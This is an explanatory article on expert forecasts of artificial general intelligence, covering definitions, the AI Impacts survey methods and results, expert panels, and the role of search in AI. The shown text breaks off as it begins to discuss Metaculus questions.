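# Expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence and the limits of search-based AI

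## What is being forecast, and what search means in AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Researchers have been forecasting its arrival for decades, and their dates still lie decades apart, partly because they use different tests for AGI and partly because they disagree about how to build it. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that learn from data. Researchers disagree about whether extending this approach will be enough or whether such systems also need explicit search, which means planning by generating possible sequences of steps and comparing them.

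### One machine, several definitions

The charter of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). This description doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", or whether to measure it in hours, wages or number of tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and gives them a stricter definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more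 than five times the cost of human labour.

The research group AI Impacts, which runs the longest-running series of surveys, avoids the term AGI and instead asks some researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour (FAOL). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL exists when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

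Suppose a company sells a machine that does all desk work better and more cheaply than nearly any professional but cannot do manual work. This machine is AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. It is not HLMI, because a plumber is still better at the task of fitting a pipe, and it does not bring about FAOL, because plumbing is an occupation it cannot automate. Whether it is AGI under OpenAI's charter depends on whether desk work makes up most economically valuable work. If the machine cost three times a human wage, it would still meet the institute's definition, but it would fall short of the HLMI standard even on paperwork.

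Because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, HLMI should be at least as hard to reach as FAOL, or very nearly. Yet researchers expect FAOL much later, by 56 years in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know why. One of their guesses is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". The FAOL group had also just estimated when the work of truck drivers and surgeons, among others, would be automated. If the guess is right, some of those who gave a date for HLMI were actually forecasting something close to a machine that does only desk work.

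The abbreviation HLMI doesn't always mean the same thing either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, uses it for *human-level* machine intelligence. This means machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a much lower bar than requiring them to do every task.

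A capability can also exist long before anyone uses it widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it has measurable effects on the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. The same report, which language models mostly drafted under human direction, loses this distinction when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, a reading that the survey's instruction to respondents rules out.

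### How to read a forecast made of probabilities

Few careful forecasters name a single year. AI Impacts asks half its respondents by what year they think HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is within each of three set time horizons. Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

Suppose a forecaster gives 2032, 2045 and 2100 as the years by which AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Her median date is 2045, which means she thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it, not that she expects it in 2045. Nor is 2045 her most likely year. She puts 40% on the thirteen years from 2032 to 2045, about three percentage points a year, and another 40% on the next fifty-five years, less than one point a year. The last 10% lies beyond 2100. AGI arriving in 2035 would surprise her, but her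 forecast allows for it, and one early arrival would not show that she forecasts badly. Judging that would require many forecasts with known outcomes.

To find a group's median date, AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards certainty) to each person's three points. It then averages the curves and takes the year in which the average crosses 50% (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). That year may not match anyone's own forecast. Suppose one of two forecasters is certain that AGI will arrive by 2035 and the other is certain that it will not arrive before 2080. Their average curve stays at exactly 50% for the forty-five years between, so a slight change of mind by either of them could move the median date by decades. The fitted curves also cannot represent a chance that AGI never arrives, because they all climb towards 100%.

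Some median forecast dates are conditional on AGI arriving. The Forecasting Research Institute first asks for the chance that more than half its panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then asks what year this will happen if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050. If we treat these as one person's answers, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so the unconditional median date is some years after 2050.

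### A small search, worked by hand

Search is easiest to see in a puzzle. The eight-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame with one empty square, and the player may slide any neighbouring tile into the gap. Here the dot marks the gap:

```
Start        Goal
1 2 3        1 2 3
4 · 6        4 5 6
7 5 8        7 8 ·
```

A program needs four things: a way to write down a state (here, an arrangement of the tiles), a starting state, a list of the legal moves from any state, and a goal test to check whether a state is a solution. Four tiles can move from the start, so the first level of the tree has four positions. After any of those slides three tiles can move, but moving one of them only undoes the last slide. That leaves two new positions on each branch, for a total of eight on the second level. In the table, a slash separates the rows of the frame.

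| First slide | Position after it | Tiles out of place | New positions after a second slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 down | 1 · 3 / 4 2 6 / 7 5 8 | 3 | · 1 3 / 4 2 6 / 7 5 8 and 1 3 · / 4 2 6 / 7 5 8 |
| 4 right | 1 2 3 / · 4 6 / 7 5 8 | 3 | · 2 3 / 1 4 6 / 7 5 8 and 1 2 3 / 7 4 6 / · 5 8 |
| 6 left | 1 2 3 / 4 6 · / 7 5 8 | 3 | 1 2 · / 4 6 3 / 7 5 8 and 1 2 3 / 4 6 8 / 7 5 · |
| 5 up | 1 2 3 / 4 5 6 / 7 · 8 | 1 | 1 2 3 / 4 5 6 / · 7 8 and 1 2 3 / 4 5 6 / 7 8 · (goal) |

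A program with no guidance generates every position on the first level before it starts the second. If it leaves the "5 up" branch until last, it generates all twelve positions before it finds the answer. The third column shows the number of tiles out of place. Counting them is an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without following it to the end. A program that always continues from the position with the lowest score generates the four first slides, picks "5 up", generates two more positions and stops at the goal, after six positions in all.

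The saving matters because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. But the guidance can be wrong. In harder arrangements, the solver has to move a correctly placed tile out of the way, which temporarily worsens the count. Programmers can write an evaluation function by hand, as here, or let a program learn one from experience.

### Symbols, networks and written-out reasoning

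The puzzle solver is a small example of symbolic AI, the branch of the field that works with explicit symbols and rules. A person can read its states and moves and check that each slide is legal. Symbolic AI also includes planners, which look for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a desired one, and proof checkers, which confirm that each line of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. Symbolic AI and search overlap but are not the same, since a proof checker that only verifies a finished proof does no searching.

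In deep learning, by contrast, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights in a many-layered neural network to reduce its errors on training data. What the network learns is stored in these weights rather than in rules written by people. A large language model (LLM) is a network of this kind trained to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to make it useful. It answers a question by predicting one piece, adding it to the text, and predicting the next.

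Given the puzzle above in words, a language model might write "slide 5 up, then slide 8 left" without generating any of the other positions. It might also write a slide that the rules forbid, since a bare model has no separate list of legal moves and no goal test. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. This training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes similar ones more likely. In its chain of thought, the model may try a slide, reach a dead end and go back, which is much of what the search program does. But no program outside the model keeps track of the untried branches, so the model can lose track of one or visit the same position twice. Developers can attach a planner or a checker to do this bookkeeping, and the result is a neuro-symbolic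 system.

### Where the two questions meet

A forecast of AGI depends partly on whether the forecaster thinks today's systems lack a necessary component. Planning by search is one candidate. The argument for it is that early mistakes can derail a long task, so a system should compare several courses of action before committing to one, and predicting the next piece of text doesn't guarantee that it will. The counterargument is that a large enough network can learn to make these comparisons itself, in its weights or its chain of thought. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training looking at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timelines, so agreeing on one definition of AGI would not end the disagreement.

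Whether researchers think AI is missing something does not determine how soon they expect AGI. A researcher may believe that a component is missing but expect someone to add it next year, perhaps because it already works in another kind of program. Another may think that nothing is missing in principle and still expect a long wait for computing power, or for robots that can do physical work such as plumbing.

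An October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews gives some evidence that people do combine the views this way. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it already exists or will arrive within five years. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. The sample is small, and the reported question was about breakthroughs in general, not search.

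Today's AI systems can already do a great deal, whatever they still lack. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the likely onset of AGI, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that took seconds in 2023. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merges, a figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The systems' judgement lags behind these abilities. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations for its own researchers, the staff found none of the evaluations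 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that on real research work these systems handle far shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing.

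## Surveys of AI researchers on the date of human-level AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues list surveys of AI experts about human-level AI from 2009, 2011 and 2012–13, and from every year between 2016 and 2019. The definitions vary too much for the whole list to show a trend. But Grace has led four surveys with nearly identical questions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the date by which respondents see an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has come closer each time.

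### The dates, from 2012 to 2024

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 on when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) made that definition stricter, producing the definition of HLMI that AI Impacts has used ever since. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them (21%) replied. As a group, the respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. In 2017 Toby Walsh put almost the same question to a broader range of specialists. The median date was 2061 among AI experts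 and 2065 among robotics experts, so the late date was not specific to machine-learning researchers.

The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* had 524 respondents out of 2,652 invited. It produced a date of 2060, although its definition of HLMI was easier to meet. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the 2019 team changed many of the original questions. AI Impacts kept almost all of the 2016 wording in 2022, and its survey of 738 researchers also produced a date of 2060.

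In October 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey invitations from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 responses. The respondents' forecast date for human-level AI was 2047. For the fourth round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people responded, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake. The remaining group's forecast date was 2042.

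| Asked | Who answered | Replies (response rate) | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI experts | — | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) | 2061 |
| 2017 | AI experts and robotics experts | — | Almost the same as HLMI | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
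| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 (20%) | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052, of whom 1,580 counted (10%) | HLMI | 2042 |

The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the 2023 round. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the last two rounds. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added venues held views similar to those from the original two, so the longer mailing list is a less likely explanation. Among respondents who answered by naming years, the change was also too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0001).

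Respondents' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. The expected date moved one year earlier on average, but later for 11 tasks. Of the 18 tasks that appear in both the 2016 and later rounds, 15 had moved later, even as HLMI moved earlier. The changes for tasks are smaller partly because dates in the near future have less room to move than dates decades away. But if researchers worked out their HLMI date from the tasks they expect AI to do first, the two should at least move in the same direction. It seems more likely that many of them answer the HLMI question from a general impression of how fast the field is progressing.

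The average also combines groups with very different forecasts. In 2016, respondents whose first degree was from Asia gave HLMI an even chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those whose first degree was from North America. The medians for the two largest national groups, China and the United States, were 28 and 76 years. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also found a significant gap between Asia and North America. Seniority and citation count did not predict respondents' forecasts in 2016.

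Even the fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, records what researchers thought in December 2024, before they had seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026. The release of one chatbot may have helped to move the forecast date by thirteen years, so the same researchers might no longer say 2042.

### How three answers become one date

The 2023 survey's date of 2047 is the year when the average of the respondents' fitted curves crosses 50%. Combining the same answers differently would give a different year.

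The curve that AI Impacts fits to each person's three answers is a gamma distribution, whose formula for the chance that the event has happened within *t* years is

```
F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) · θ^k)  ×  ∫ from 0 to t of  x^(k−1) · e^(−x/θ) dx
```

Increasing θ stretches the curve out in time, while k determines whether it rises at once or starts slowly. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't fit all three points exactly, so the researchers choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. They then average everyone's probability for each future year.

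An example with three invented respondents shows the effect of this. Their answers lie exactly on gamma curves with k = 1, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The formula then simplifies to F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the respondent's median in years, so the chance that HLMI has not arrived halves every m years.

- A gives a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 50.
- B gives a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66.
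- C gives a 10% chance within 30 years, 50% within 200 and 90% within 664.

| Years from now | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 29% | 3% | 23% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 7% | 39% |
| 30 | 75% | 65% | 10% | 50% |
| 40 | 84% | 75% | 13% | 57% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 29% | 75% |

The average of the three people's probabilities crosses 50% after 30 years. The median of their individual medians (15, 20 and 200 years) is 20 years, and the mean is 78. The combined forecast therefore depends heavily on the method used to combine their answers.

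The methods differ in how much weight they give C's forecast. The median of medians depends only on C being later than B, so it would stay at 20 years whether C said 25 years or 2,000. C's forecast dominates the mean of medians. Averaging the curves falls between the two. C gives HLMI almost no chance in the next few decades, which lowers the average probability, so A and B together have to become quite confident before the group reaches 50%. If C had said 25 years instead of 200, the group's median would have dropped to about 19 years.

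The way answers are combined seems to have affected the date in the real data too. The 2016 survey's headline date, 2061, comes from averaging the respondents' curves. But when Grace and colleagues compare their respondents with Walsh's, whose results are medians, they give their own group's date as 2057 and describe the comparison in a footnote as one of medians. The four-year difference is small, but it could be much larger with other answers. AI Impacts (2024) has published a report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse survey forecasts of this kind.

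The averaged curve is also sensitive to the number of sceptics. Adding a second respondent who agrees with C moves the group's date from 30 years to about 48, and adding a third moves it to 69. No individual forecast has changed, but the share of respondents who think in centuries has risen from a third to three-fifths. The headline date therefore partly reflects what fraction of researchers think HLMI is very far away, and that fraction can shift with the wording of a question.

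### The later date for the easier target

The respondents who answered about occupations rather than tasks gave much later dates in every round:

| Asked | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI respondents answered about every task, so the target that should come last got the earlier date. Sarma and colleagues misread this gap as the difference between an easy target and a hard one. In describing the 2023 results, they give HLMI Müller and Bostrom's older definition, which requires only *most* professions. That definition would explain the gap as a long wait between most occupations and the last few.

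Her own team's data from 2016 count against one of Grace's guesses, that "occupation" brings physical work to mind. The FAOL respondents expected machines to take over truck driving in 10 to 13 years, depending on where the respondents had studied, and surgery in 31 to 46. Both are physical jobs, and both dates were at or before the group's date for HLMI. The respondents expected AI research, which is desk work, to take much longer, at 80 to 124 years. Their colleagues in the HLMI group gave an even chance that machines would do everything, including AI research, within 45 years.

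AI researchers know their own job in detail and can list the parts that no current system manages, but they may know surgery only from the outside. So a better explanation may be that people give later dates the more concretely they picture the work. The order of the survey questions would strengthen this effect. Before the final question, the FAOL respondents had given dates for four jobs, then named and dated an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case fresh in their minds. The HLMI respondents had only the abstract phrase "every task". This is also a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions, or by having some of the HLMI group name the hardest task they can think of before they answer.

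The two questions also differ in that only the HLMI group had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI, which would make their forecasts later. But this difference could explain the whole gap of sixty or seventy years only if respondents thought a very long interruption of science was quite likely.

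The averaging method exaggerates any gap between the two groups. In 2023 the HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and the FAOL group gave a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years. At 50%, the difference was sixty-nine years. A flat curve reaches 50% late, and small differences in probability become large differences in years. If the FAOL wording leads more respondents to think in centuries, as in the invented example, the group's 50% date can move decades later even though most respondents would have answered either question in much the same way.

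Grace and colleagues don't settle why the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) differ. They write that if the two questions describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that people's answers depend partly on how a question is worded. In that case, there's no good reason to treat the HLMI date as the researchers' real opinion and the FAOL date as an oddity. Pooling the two groups' curves for the 2023 round would give a date between 2047 and 2116. The HLMI question gets more attention partly because more people answered it, 1,714 compared with 774 for FAOL.

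### Asking for a year, or asking for a probability

A subtler change of wording also shifts the forecast date. Some surveys ask for the number of years until HLMI reaches a given probability, while others ask for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Both answers are points on the same curve, so a person who answers "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years.

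In the 2023 survey, respondents who filled in years gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 17 years (by 2040), while those who filled in probabilities gave it the same chance within 34 years (by 2057). This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift that drew news coverage to the survey. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

A plausible explanation is that people with no firm view are influenced by the question's format. Someone asked for the chances at 10, 20 and 50 years may spread them across that range, say 10%, 30% and 60%, which puts the even-chance date about 40 years away. Someone asked to supply the years isn't prompted to think 50 years ahead, and may write 5, 15 and 40. Psychologists had seen this pattern in other kinds of forecast before AI Impacts ran its first survey, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance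 in that literature on which format gives more accurate answers, so they averaged over the two.

In its third approach, AI Impacts estimates the date indirectly by asking respondents how long they have worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If a researcher has spent six years on machine translation and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the remaining four-fifths would take 24 more years at the same rate. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

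This projection gives only uncertain support for the earlier date, because it has two faults that bias it in opposite directions. It assumes a constant rate of progress, but 60% of the respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, which would bring human-level performance closer. Each projection also covers only one area, and machines won't be able to do every task until the slowest area reaches human level, which will happen later than in the median area.

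A few answers contradict each other outright. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected full automation of labour in 104 years and the automation of AI researchers in 109. Full automation includes AI researchers, so their automation cannot come later. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions" because of inconsistencies like these and the HLMI–FAOL gap.

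Some respondents have criticized the survey questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios left unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when people would achieve it. He was objecting to the questions on human extinction, but vagueness about capabilities could equally affect forecasts of the date, since few people have a settled picture of a machine that does every task.

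In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers the charge of inconsistency by explaining that the team deliberately asks about several topics in more than one way to see whether unimportant changes of wording affect the answers. When they do, the team keeps all the versions and points out the differences when it reports the results. The team also had test respondents think aloud while taking the survey, to find out how they understood the questions. This is a good defence of the survey as research, and other surveys that ask a single question in a single way may contain framing effects just as large that nobody can detect. But it does not make the dates more reliable. The answers move by 17 years with the layout of the form, and by 69 with the choice between "task" and "occupation", so the survey is not simply measuring precise beliefs with some noise.

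The framing of the question affects comparisons between rounds less than it affects the dates themselves. If a form pushes answers later by about the same amount each time, that bias cancels out in a comparison of 2022 with 2023. The shift in 2023 was also large enough to be visible despite the framing. Even respondents who got the form that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for all respondents combined in 2022.

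### The researchers who don't reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not respond, and in December 2024 about 90% did not. Nonrespondents may think differently from respondents, and there are enough of them to change the median. If all the 2023 nonrespondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2100, the median researcher would too, whatever the respondents said. Confidence that the sample is representative therefore has to come from evidence about why people don't reply.

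Most people invited to the 2023 survey did not respond, and most of those never saw a question, so the questions cannot have put them off. Only around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the final page. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, which 90% answered, was about the number of years until AI researchers would be automatable. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but some people may have recognised AI Impacts or not wanted to speculate about the future of AI.

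AI Impacts also pays participants about $50 each and sends many reminders, so that the sample does not consist only of enthusiasts. Grace doesn't accept that 15% is a low response rate. The median rate in an analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 was 26%, but the same analysis found lower rates for longer mailing lists, and one would expect about 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people. The comparison is fair, but nonresponse is still a problem even if other large surveys share it.

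A second check compares the people who replied with those who did not. In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared public information on 406 respondents and 399 randomly chosen people who had not replied. The two groups differed little in citation count, seniority, gender or country of origin. The differences were larger in 2023. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, though they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did.

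To estimate roughly how much the second difference could matter, suppose half of the people invited had studied in Asia. Responding at 84% of the average rate, they would make up 42% of the respondents instead of 50%. If their dates were 44 years earlier than everyone else's, which was the gap with North Americans in 2016, weighting them correctly would move a simple average by 8% of 44 years, or about three and a half years. This bias makes the survey's date too late, but it is small compared with the effects of wording.

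The 2016 team acknowledged that these checks can rule out a large bias only from the characteristics they measured. The most important characteristic here is when a person expects human-level AI, which is unknown for those who didn't reply. AI Impacts has indirect evidence on a related worry, that people alarmed about AI are keener to take part. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as the whole group. But this evidence concerns the risk questions, and a researcher who has never thought much about AI's social impact could still have an unusual view of how fast it is improving. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that these surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which is the opposite of critics'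 usual concern.

### The people building the newest systems

AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the companies that build the most advanced systems have been publishing less in the venues it draws from. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the fourth round think the sample under-represents these companies' staff. This gap probably has nothing to do with reminders or payments.

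A survey at one of these companies suggests how different their answers might be. Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees in August 2026 what they expected, and the polling firm Morning Consult put similar questions to 10,980 US adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) also reports that over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs.

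These answers don't give a date for HLMI, because an employee who expects AI to do four-fifths of her present work may not expect it to do the last fifth, or other jobs such as plumbing. NDTV adds that 95% of the staff expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year, so most of them evidently don't take their forecast to mean the end of their jobs. Still, their answers are hard to reconcile with forecasts that put an even chance of HLMI as late as 2042, let alone an even chance of FAOL as late as 2098.

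People disagree about how much weight to give these employees. They use the newest systems every day and may know about models that outsiders have not seen. They also chose to work at a company whose purpose assumes that AI will become very powerful, and their livelihoods depend on its success. If each person counted equally, they would hardly change the AI Impacts result, since even all 1,334 of them, including those who are not researchers, would be a small addition to a mailing list of almost 20,000. A survey that counts every published author equally measures what the field thinks. If good forecasts depend on knowledge of the latest systems, these few people should get far more weight than their number, but a survey offers no neutral way to decide how much.

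The Cybernews poll of October 2026 also produced very early dates, though the reasons are hard to separate. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer falls in the last of these bands, which means 2029 to 2031. Only 3.9% said AGI was impossible.

Compared with 2042, this looks like another drop of more than ten years. Some of the drop may be real, since the respondents had seen nearly two more years of progress than those of December 2024. But Cybernews also asked about an easier milestone, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition has no requirements about cost or physical work, and the system need not do *every* task. A fifth of the respondents said that such a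 system exists in 2026, which no one could sensibly say of HLMI. The poll also included researchers who had written preprints, which are not peer-reviewed, along with those who had written peer-reviewed papers. With only 103 respondents, any of its percentages could be off by several points by chance alone. Until AI Impacts or someone else puts the earlier questions to the earlier population again, no one can tell how much of the difference comes from new opinions and how much from a new question.

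### Whether researchers can forecast their own field

Even if everyone had replied and the wording had made no difference, the survey would show only what AI researchers believe, and they could be wrong. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about non-technical factors that affect the pace of progress, such as money and regulation.

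The 2016 paper cites a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts predicted political outcomes less well than crude statistical extrapolation did. Grace and colleagues still saw two reasons for hope. First, progress in many technologies, such as computer chips and solar panels, has been surprisingly regular over long periods even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable, so researchers who know the trends in their field could use them to make forecasts. Second, the average of many people's forecasts is often much better than the forecast of a random member of the group.

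Averaging forecasts improves accuracy when forecasters make different mistakes that cancel out. This helps less with AI researchers, who read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations. Between 2022 and 2023, their average forecast moved thirteen years earlier. If they had all overlooked the same thing in 2022, surveying four times as many of them would not have corrected the error. The larger 2023 sample does give a narrower margin of error around 2047, but that margin measures how closely the respondents' average matches the average of all such researchers, not how accurate their forecasts are. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" also warns that individual forecasts remained as scattered as before, so the narrower margin does not mean that researchers agree more.

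AI experts' shared mistake may lately have been too much caution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. The comparison covers a short period and mostly near-term capabilities, so it is weak evidence on whether 2042 is too late a date for human-level AI.

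In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace makes a modest case for surveying researchers anyway. Governments and companies deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology already rely on some guess about the future. Where nobody has a trustworthy model, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own unspoken guess. She also writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

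The surveys support some claims about researchers' opinions more firmly than they support any particular date. In 2023, AI researchers as a group gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so they neither dismiss human-level AI as a distant fantasy nor consider it certain to come soon. The surveys are less useful for choosing a year to plan around. The fourth round produced two dates, 2042 and 2098, for what may be the same event, and the answers don't show which of the two questions the respondents understood better.

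## Expert panels, forecasting platforms and trend models

AI Impacts invites whoever has published recently, so each round of its survey reaches a somewhat different group. Other forecasts come from panels that question the same people repeatedly, platforms that let anyone revise a forecast at any time, and models that extrapolate from measured trends. Their dates for something like AGI range from 2027 to the late 2050s.

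### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. AI researchers are a minority of its experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The same questions were also answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

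In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI under its strict definition, which covers every desk occupation but no manual work. The experts' median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

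To get the experts' overall chance by each year, multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065, it passes 50% around 2057.

This calculation treats two group medians as if one person had given both. Suppose three panelists answer 95% and 2050, 80% and 2070, and 50% and 2040. The medians are 80% and 2050, a pair that none of them gave, and the median of their overall dates could be quite different from the date calculated from that pair. So 2057 is a rough correction to the headline year and may not be any panelist's own estimate.

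The question is also about when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after the first system meets the definition. Questions about what a panel will conclude are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers found such an error.

Panelists who were surveyed twice expected AI to have a larger impact the second time, on average. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, they rated the impact AI will have had by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought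 "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

However, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point. This change is much smaller than the thirteen-year jump in the AI Impacts surveys, though it concerns AI's impact, not its arrival date.

### Metaculus and its two kinds of general AI

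Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. It has two long-running questions about general AI, and both require a single unified system to meet four conditions.

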